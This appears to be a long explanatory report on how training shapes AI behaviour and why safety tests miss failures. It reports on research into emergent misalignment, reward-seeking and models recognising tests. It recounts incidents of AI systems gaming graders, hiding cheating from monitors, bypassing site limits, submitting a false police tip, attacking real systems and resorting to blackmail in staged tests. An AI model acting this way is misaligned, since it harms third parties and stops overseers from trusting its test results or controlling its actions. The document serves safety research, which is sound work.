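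However, accuracy and robustness tend to rise together when models differ a lot. A much larger classifier in the same study scored 86.2% on ordinary photographs and 55.5% on pixelated ones, so a developer who chose it for its ordinary accuracy would also have got a much more robust model. The link nearly vanished among copies with the same ordinary score. Correlated traits may therefore help a developer choose between generations of models but help little in the final choice between near-identical checkpoints.

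### Emergent misalignment

In language models, training on one narrow behaviour can change many others. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original discovery, which Betley and others published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of examples in which a user asked for Python code and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without any warning. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This spread from narrow to broad misconduct is called emergent misalignment.

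A team at OpenAI soon found that training data other than insecure code could also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on these answers and tested them on 44 questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. Wrong answers in every field led to broad misalignment, and correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice first suggested robbing a bank.

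The team also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, where they gave a reasoning model higher rewards for inaccurate answers. This is closer to the argument about filters, because a reward is only a number and contains no description of a villainous character. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

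They found support for this inside GPT-4o. Using the same kind of tool as Soubki and colleagues, they broke the network's activations into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after the bad training. A feature they call "toxic persona" had the strongest influence on misalignment. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misconduct.

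In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) removed a small set of directions from the activations of a 14-billion-parameter model throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size changed nothing. However, removing the original set also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so Nadaf did not separate the misalignment from that behaviour.

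### The persona selection model

One explanation is that the model learns these traits together, as parts of a character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* argues that, to predict human writing well in pre-training, a network has to simulate the people in it, both real and fictional. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and an example of how the Assistant behaves is also evidence about what sort of character it is. The model learns which traits go together from human writing, in which someone who plants flaws in other people's software is likely to be unpleasant in other ways.

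Behaviours that change together can be linked by something other than morality, such as a historical period. According to Astral Codex Ten, some of the researchers behind the insecure-code study trained a model to use 19th-century names for birds. The model then behaved like a 19th-century person more generally, and said that a woman's place was in the home.

Anthropic was similarly surprised when it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks and the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a wish for world domination. The wish for domination went away when the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, a method known as inoculation prompting. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play. If this is right, the effect of a reward depends on both the rewarded act and what that act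 implies about the model's character. A developer who records only whether the model cheated would not distinguish cheating that was requested from cheating that was not.

Anthropic is confident that the account describes an important part of how today's assistants behave, but less sure that it is complete. Post-training might also give a model goals of its own, separate from any character, and longer post-training might make future models less like characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that a shift towards bad characters is only part of what happens. After insecure-code training, prompts asking for different characters produced less varied activations, which suggests that the model had become worse at representing characters. If this damage causes some of the broad misconduct, we can't assume that training on good conduct will have an equal and opposite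 effect.

### Rewarding good conduct

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether good behaviour in one area carries over to others. They first compared the company's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on a large set of alignment evaluations. Models that did well on one evaluation tended to do slightly better on others. The average correlation was only about 0.11, but this is more than chance would produce.

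The researchers then listed 15 traits, such as truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction, and generated difficult conversations in 12 fields that called for these traits. In one reinforcement-learning run, these conversations replaced 5% of the usual training data. A comparison model used the same amount of computation but only the usual data.

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other teams had built independently, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 gains and three losses were statistically significant.

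Two further runs tested whether the traits carried over from one field to another. A model whose trait training covered only health beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by 11.3 points on average. On coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, though a lot of cheating remained. A general measure of misalignment improved by only 3.7 points, which could be chance. A model whose trait training excluded health and science improved on health evaluations about as much as the full version did.

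In the most useful control, the team kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. None of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven when the team rewarded the traits. The improvement therefore came from selection, not simply from exposure to the subject matter. This is strong evidence that selecting on tested behaviour can also change untested behaviour.

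Some of the gain may be less valuable than it looks, because the trait-trained model also refused more often. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% in everyday chat, up from 1.5%. But refusals can't explain all of the gain, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team counted only questions that neither model refused.

Another possibility is that the model had become better at recognising tests. To check this, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked at 16 evaluations based on real user traffic. The trait-trained model won 14 of them, but its average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 points for the whole set of evaluations. We would expect a smaller gain on real traffic if part of the improvement were specific to tests, though the comparison is rough because the two sets measure different things.

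The good behaviour also seemed to last. After further training on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model's score on the misalignment measure fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for another model. But the other model had no reinforcement learning, so the difference may come from heavy reinforcement learning in general rather than from the traits.

### Misconduct that stays tied to a context

Training on good examples can also hide a bad trait without removing it. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues tried similar remedies and then changed the test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture.

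The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python text, as in the insecure examples. A model trained on only 20% insecure code now gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Some misalignment remained after the researchers trained a misaligned model on 10,000 good conversations.

The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the others were harmless. When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the mixture, the model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. An evaluator who didn't know what was in the training data would have little reason to ask about fishing.

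In a study published in August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic found this kind of boundary in a more realistic setting. They used the version of Claude mentioned earlier, which they had trained on badly flawed tasks and, according to Astral Codex Ten, nicknamed Hacker Opus. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless the researchers presented the request as a graded task.

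This result is puzzling because Anthropic's earlier cheating model had become broadly misaligned. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Hacker Opus may treat hacking a grader as a way to get through training, and so doesn't need to see itself as a villain. In the original insecure-code study, models did not become broadly misaligned if the user said the code was for a security class. But Dubiński and colleagues revisited the security-class data and found that GPT-4.1 did become misaligned when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. Giving a model an acceptable reason for bad behaviour may therefore limit where misalignment appears without removing it.

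Rewards can teach a model to behave badly in some situations even after developers have trained it to have a good character. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught the open model gpt-oss-20b a short constitution that included rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form. After 60 steps of this second stage, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of the maths versions, compared with 82% for the original model given the same rewards without character training. By step 120 the difference had almost disappeared.

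A model trained without the rule against harm resisted about as well at first, so the initial resistance did not depend on that rule either. The character-trained models' reasoning did differ from the original model's. They argued before 92% of their harmful answers that their rules did not apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers.

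After a separate run that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the character-trained models still cheated less than the original on written tasks unlike those in training. But the constitution that improved this behaviour also made some of the rewarded cheating harder to detect. On the coding tests, monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating.

### Following the grader

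A model's set of behaviours can also look like the wanted one because the model attends to what earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tests for this by training two copies of each model on invented documents with opposite messages. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows how far the model follows the grader.

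The documents describe what each party wants but never show an AI acting on it, so the model can't imitate an example. In early trials the documents described only one party, and models often assumed that the others wanted the same thing. Giving the two parties opposite preferences solves this problem.

The team applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish.

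| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With the second set of documents, the late checkpoint looked more honest than the early one, but its honesty had come to depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted. A developer who saw only the results from that set would wrongly conclude that training had made the model more honest.

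The same shift appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints more often followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their choices in conflicts between those other parties changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents. The increase was clear on short programming problems and the promise task, but results were mixed on two of the other main evaluations.

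The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model. Even if the method favours the grader somewhat, a constant bias would not explain why the difference grew between checkpoints.

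Deference to graders appears to have spread because it accompanied success, although nobody at OpenAI set out to reward it. Deference to hints spread the same way in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. This makes OpenAI's trait results harder to interpret, since a model that had learned what alignment graders like would also improve on dozens of alignment evaluations. The gains on real user traffic make this less likely to be the full explanation, but they don't rule it out.

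### When a trait spreads and when it stays put

| Training | Where conduct changed | Where it changed little |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice in one field (Wang and colleagues) | Many unrelated questions | No clear boundary |
| Insecure code mixed with good chat (Dubiński and colleagues) | Prompts resembling the code examples | Standard questions |
| Rewards for good traits (Jagadeesh and colleagues) | Most evaluations, across fields | A minority of evaluations |
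| Flawed, hackable tasks (Qi and colleagues) | Work that looked graded | Ordinary requests |
| Harmful requests as maths (Khursheed and colleagues) | Maths versions, and partly code versions | Plain requests |

The difference most plausibly depends on whether training contained a contrast. If every example shows insecure code, then "write insecure code" and "be malicious" both fit the data, and nothing discourages the broader habit. If training also includes good conversations, malice limited to code still fits all the data, but general malice no longer does. Khursheed and colleagues built such a contrast into their rewards. Hacker Opus's training probably had one too, because developers train Claude to behave well in conversation and separately reward it for completing tasks.

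Commercial training nearly always mixes good examples with whatever bad ones slip through. This explanation therefore implies that the resulting misconduct may usually be tied to a context, and only rarely be the broad kind that is easy to notice.

Variety in the training data probably matters too. Nadaf found that a fixed amount of bad data caused more broad misalignment when it was spread over four fields. A model is less likely to link a habit to one field when training reinforces it in several. But variety isn't essential, since the effects of OpenAI's health-only training carried over to coding.

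Whether behaviour learned in training carries over to untested situations might also depend on the kind of behaviour. Astral Codex Ten discusses a theory by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, who separates reflexes from goal-seeking. Reflexes, such as a habit of writing like clickbait, would carry over from graded training to ordinary use, while elaborate plans to beat a grader would not. The theory would explain why people who use AI models every day see irritating prose more often than sabotage, but it rests on Nostalgebraist's own experience rather than an experiment.

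### Grounds for hope and for worry

Emergent misalignment gave some safety researchers hope, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is usually pessimistic about AI. They had feared that training would produce good behaviour only in narrow areas, leaving the model otherwise indifferent to human values. But if a little bad behaviour can make a model bad in general, a little good behaviour might make it good in general, and developers would not need to test everything. OpenAI's results are the best evidence so far that good behaviour can spread in this way. Astral Codex Ten also describes Qi and colleagues' opposite result as hopeful, because it suggests that the harm from flawed tasks is limited to similar tasks.

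These two hopes are compatible only if good traits spread and bad ones don't. The experiments don't show this pattern. Bad advice spread widely when the training data contained nothing else, and rewards overrode good character wherever the two conflicted. The outcome seems to depend on how the training data are arranged, which a developer can influence but rarely knows in full.

On a pessimistic reading, a model may behave well only where it expects to be graded, and developers would still see the results they hoped for. The o3 checkpoints show that reinforcement learning can push a model in this direction, at least when it has had no safety training. Knowing that a behaviour is confined to graded work is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a model can be wrong about whether it is being tested. Khursheed and colleagues mention an incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real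 targets because it had convinced itself they were simulated.

On balance, the experiments refute the claim that selection leaves untested traits alone, but developers still need the missing tests. Researchers learned how far each trait had spread only by testing for it in new settings. If Dubiński and colleagues had stopped at the standard questions, they would have reported that mixing in good data worked. OpenAI's 44 successes in 53 evaluations are a reason to expect improvement on another evaluation of the same kind, but a real chance to seize power differs in kind from those evaluations.

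In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits gave no sign of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours seen in those incidents, including a hacking exercise that a configuration error makes impossible to solve by permitted means.

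## Kinds of behaviour that tests miss

Anthropic's audits could have come up empty for several reasons, and new tests are the right answer to only some of them. Before a test reveals an unwanted behaviour, it has to create a situation that brings the behaviour out. The model then has to misbehave while the evaluator is watching, and the evaluator has to recognise the misbehaviour. Over n test runs, the expected number of sightings is:

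sightings = n × s × b × j

Here s is the share of runs in which the situation arises, b is the probability that the model misbehaves in that situation during a test, and j is the probability that the evaluator recognises the misbehaviour. Suppose a coding assistant sometimes deletes files that the user wants to keep. In a test of 10,000 runs, 1% give it access to such files, it deletes them in 2% of those runs, and the graders notice half of the deletions. We should then expect the graders to notice one deletion.

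| Why the behaviour escapes | Effect on the formula | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| No test exists | j is close to zero, however common the behaviour is | GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 |
| The test never creates the situation | s is zero | Claude's actions on live websites, 2026 |
| Nobody can judge the result well | j is low or unknown | Open-ended research tasks, 2026 |
| The behaviour is too rare for the sample | b is tiny | Attacks on real systems during security tests, 2026 |
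| The model recognises the test | b differs between tests and use | OpenAI's newer models, 2026 |

### No test exists

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it three days later.

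The update had done well on the checks that OpenAI ran before release. It generally looked good on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group trying the new model with those of other users, people seemed to like it. OpenAI also had safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide. OpenAI used its measurements of hallucination and deception more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

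Some expert testers said the updated GPT-4o felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. There was no sycophancy score that could have blocked the update. The company weighed the testers' vague complaint against good test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

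OpenAI observed the testers' unease but gave it little weight in the release decision. It gave a lot of weight to user approval, which was worse than no information about sycophancy, because people can prefer a model that agrees with them. The update had also introduced a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A fault that pleases users could therefore get through both training and the A/B test. It is uncertain how much the new reward contributed, because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own.

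Afterwards, OpenAI started adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It planned an optional trial phase for some releases and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. These other commitments are probably more useful than the sycophancy evaluations against problems nobody has identified yet, because they allow a tester's vague complaint to hold up a release.

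Evaluators often can't write a test for a failure until they have seen an example. Anthropic says its case studies of misbehaving agents are meant to supply such examples, including agents that altered records or hid a code change, so that evaluators can measure similar failures. Tests written this way will always lag somewhat behind new failures, and OpenAI accepts that its own tests sometimes will.

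### The test never creates the situation

In other cases evaluators know which behaviour they are looking for and can score it, but their tests don't contain the circumstances that produce it. Often the tests are too short. Many safety tests send the model one prompt and grade one answer. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, explains that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

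Business Standard recounts one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they can reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. A test made up of single prompts would miss this pattern, however many prompts it included. Anthropic therefore recommends having a second model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

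Grading whole conversations produces higher failure rates than grading single answers, even if users don't escalate. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, a conversation with 20 answers would contain at least one inappropriate answer, and so fail, about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). A developer who switches from single prompts to conversations therefore can't compare the old and new failure rates directly.

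Many tests also leave out the person who would be using the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red-teaming exercises end when harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a user could do anything with it. They want researchers to compare people who have ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Their main measure, the uplift ratio, is:

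U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

If 4% of novices complete a task unaided and 20% complete it with the model, U, the ratio of the two rates, is 5. When the task is dangerous, researchers have to use a safe substitute and show that results on it predict results on the real task, which is difficult. Participants' opinions are easier to collect. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes a test of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 in which 13 of 16 participants in one biology scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. A control group working without the model would measure how many people could.

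Tools create more situations for tests to cover. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, whereas an agent can submit forms and run commands. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of cases in which Claude had access to real websites: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data behind a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to get around limits on a tool.

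Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in most of the cases, Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. When a university's analysis tool returned an error, one model found a flaw in the server and used it to finish the calculation. Another submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the last step of a form, but it expected another confirmation page and submitted the form several times.

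On 18 July, Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, and the model sent the police a false tip, written as if by someone who remembered seeing a person nearby. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic found it 72 days after it was sent.

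An evaluator listing risky behaviours might never have thought of false police tips. The situation arose by accident because the evaluation had live internet access. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, but it has cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but removes the conditions in which the behaviour appeared, so the company now has to imitate them.

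In November 2026, Anthropic published Siren, an evaluation in which six Claude models did routine tasks inside deliberately weakened sandboxes, isolated environments meant to limit what a program can reach. Something useful lay outside each sandbox. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series in 0.6% to 1.6%. Telling the models the rules of the environment reduced the attempts. The scenarios were chosen to tempt the models, so these percentages don't estimate how often the behaviour happens in ordinary use, but they show how much a test can find once it includes a situation that earlier tests lacked.

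High-stakes situations are hard to imitate in tests. Anthropic has staged scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, in which frontier models took harmful actions. Nobody can run the real versions for comparison, so we don't know how closely a model's behaviour in a staged crisis matches its behaviour in a real one.

### Nobody can judge the result well

Sometimes evaluators can observe the behaviour but can't reliably tell whether it is good. It may take years to learn whether a new research direction is worthwhile, and experts may disagree about the quality of a philosophical argument.

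METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has had this problem with its best-known measurement, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, and models remain weaker at the judgement tasks than at coding. One of these tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical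 arguments.

Weak measurement could contribute to this gap. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, so developers can't easily train a model on work that they can't score. Scores for such work may also be unreliable, so a model could be better or worse at it than it appears. But the gap might instead exist because the tasks are harder, or because people have written down less about how to do them.

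OpenAI's figures on its own research agents suggest that ease of checking is only part of the explanation. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates their success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure. Engineers can test serving code automatically, while the quality of a written explanation is a matter of opinion. If ease of checking decided the outcome, we would expect a higher success rate for serving code than for communication.

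Serving code may be difficult because it has to work inside a large existing system, or graders may be more lenient about prose, where mistakes are less obvious. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain errors that need substantial human correction, so some recorded successes may not be real. A high score is therefore weaker evidence when the work is hard to judge than when it is easy to check. A low score may be due to a poor model or a poor test.

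The difficulty also affects which tasks evaluators choose. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the need for mechanical scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks. METR acknowledges much of this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describing its tasks as much cleaner than real work and saying that agents do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it.

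The choice of test tasks can distort estimates of AI progress. On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the underlying index measures easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. METR also noted that the estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

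Safety tests have the same weakness. Developers often use AI judges to grade long conversations, but a judge may pass an answer that contains harmful information because it also contains a warning. Business Standard mentions an Anthropic test called TASTE, in which a model assesses proposals for safety research. The model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the researchers agree with each other. If they agree only 65% of the time, the model is close to the best possible result.

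Evaluators who can't judge the thing they care about tend to measure something easier, such as how often a model refuses. Ryan cites Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would do well on a refusal test but fail someone who needed support.

### The behaviour is too rare for the sample

A test can create the right situation and grade it perfectly but still miss misbehaviour that happens only occasionally. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview, which found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (one in 10,000) and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002% (one in 500,000). Most suites of a few hundred tasks would not catch either behaviour, even if every task gave the model an opportunity.

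Broken tasks also limit what a test can measure. METR does not report the length of task that models complete 99% of the time, partly because this would take many more tasks and partly because a few broken ones would have a large effect. If 1% of the tasks are impossible to solve, a perfect model scores 99%, the same score that a model failing 1% of tasks would get on a test with no broken tasks.

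The cybersecurity incidents show how much material evaluators may have to search to find rare behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside partner had built the tests, and the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports, for example, that one model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

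Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It reviewed about 141,000 transcripts from tests where it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, the earliest from April. The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting material to share with METR.

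Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring about the period and the kinds of incident the search covered, but the result depends on Claude's ability to recognise serious misconduct by other Claude models.

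Quoting four incidents in 481 million transcripts as a tiny rate would be misleading, because most of those transcripts gave the model no chance to attack a real system. The rate must have been far higher among tests that combined hacking instructions with an accidental internet connection.

### The model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It becomes a problem for coverage when the model behaves differently as a result. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may give the answers that evaluators expect. Models can recognise a test from inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses.

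The effect on a measured failure rate is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of tests that the model recognises, r its rate of misconduct when it believes a situation is real, and t its rate when it recognises a test. The evaluator measures:

b = (1 − a) × r + a × t

If a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real, and behaves perfectly in the 80% of tests it recognises, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.4%. If a later model recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to 0.1%. The developer would see a fourfold improvement, although the later model behaves no better in real use.

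Evaluators can estimate a by counting the transcripts in which a model writes that it may be in a test. But a model can draw that conclusion without writing it down, so the count may be too low. A model can also mention the possibility without changing its behaviour. The rate of awareness therefore doesn't show how far off the results are. To work that out, an evaluator would need to know r and t separately, and r is what the test was supposed to measure.

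Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In the report's main argument, Anthropic says that hidden, severe misalignment is very unlikely to be present in all contexts. For hidden, severe misalignment confined to certain contexts, it argues instead that the expected harm is low, and it concedes that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. This caution makes sense, because a model that misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it has a context-dependent fault, which is the kind that tests are worst at finding.

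Good test results might not distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one. After reading Anthropic's published assessment of Claude 4, the writer nostalgebraist asked, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, whether a deceptive and misaligned model would have produced the same observations. Nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Claude 4 was such a model, but very little of that doubt came from the evidence in the assessment.

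Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's Hacker Opus behaved worse when a task looked graded, and the belief that targets were simulated probably contributed to the cybersecurity incidents. In such cases t is higher than r, so tests overstate how much misconduct to expect in ordinary use, unless the model mistakes a real situation for a test.

### Untested capabilities and untested dispositions

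If nobody tests a capability, developers may underestimate it. A model might be able to do something useful or dangerous that no evaluator has asked for in the right way. This can happen even to a company paying close attention. In a securities filing quoted by thezvi, Anthropic admits that it has failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own development until after it occurred.

A capability can also decline without anyone noticing. OpenAI's training on beneficial traits made a few evaluation results worse, and the researchers knew this only because they had run those evaluations. Basic skills are especially easy to overlook because developers compete on difficult tasks. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* notes that most benchmarks measure how far a model's abilities extend. Google's new test has 544 elementary prompts and checks whether a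 model gets simple questions and slight variations of them right every time. A model that solves a hard problem once may still be unreliable on easy ones, so evaluators who don't test the easy ones can also overestimate the model.

If no test measures a disposition, the developer cannot select on it, so the trait depends on the training data and on what carries over from training in other situations. For example, Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic investigated why Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests and concluded that the original source was internet text portraying AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. Anthropic says newer models no longer behave this way. The company could work on the problem because it had built a scenario that exposed it.

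Users keep trying new things with a model, so they will often discover a useful capability that its developer missed, but a disposition may stay hidden until the situation that triggers it occurs, and by then the model may have access to something important. The worst combination is an underestimated capability and an untested disposition to misuse it. Anthropic's argument about misalignment relies partly on its models being unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Anthropic lists as another limitation that they may be stronger than it believes.

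### Behaviours with more than one explanation

Some real failures fit more than one row of the table. OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o mainly because it had no release test for sycophancy, but sycophancy was also difficult to judge. Users judged the model in the A/B test, and they liked it. Anyone designing a sycophancy test has to decide where warmth becomes flattery, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

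Rare behaviour is especially easy to confuse with behaviour that appears only in a particular situation. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on partly poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers about a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers about a fishing trip were misaligned. In a random sample of conversations, few of which mention fish, this would look like a very rare fault that could occur in any conversation. An evaluator can tell the two apart by varying the circumstances. If the rate jumps when one detail changes, the behaviour depends on the situation, and a few prompts chosen to recreate that situation will reveal more than thousands of random ones.

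The Siren results are also ambiguous about why misuse fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to under 2% for the newest models. Anthropic's training may have improved after the incidents, or the newer models may be better at recognising a deliberately weakened sandbox. The percentages alone can't show which, but the improvement is most likely at least partly real, since explicit rules also reduced the attempts and Anthropic had good reason to train against them.

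An attempt to seize power combines almost all of these difficulties. Developers can only simulate the opportunity in tests, and attempts might be rare even if the opportunity were real.

### Where more testing helps

Running the same test more times increases only n in the formula. This helps when the behaviour is rare and the other factors are reasonably large. If 10,000 runs produce one sighting on average, 100,000 runs will produce ten. But if s or j is zero, the product stays at zero no matter how many runs there are. If OpenAI had made its A/B test a hundred times larger in April 2025, it would only have become more certain that users liked the new model.

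New tests can catch behaviours that were missed because nobody had measured them or created the situations in which they appear. OpenAI's sycophancy evaluations and Anthropic's Siren are examples. Such tests work only for failures that someone has already seen or imagined, and a developer still has to give the results some weight in its decision.

When results are hard to judge, extra graders help if their mistakes are independent. If each of five graders is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But AI graders tend to share biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and adding more graders with the same bias does not remove it.

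More testing can be harmful when a model recognises the test and behaves differently. The average result gets closer to the model's behaviour in tests, so the margin of error narrows around a wrong estimate of how the model behaves outside them.

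## What a clean test result shows

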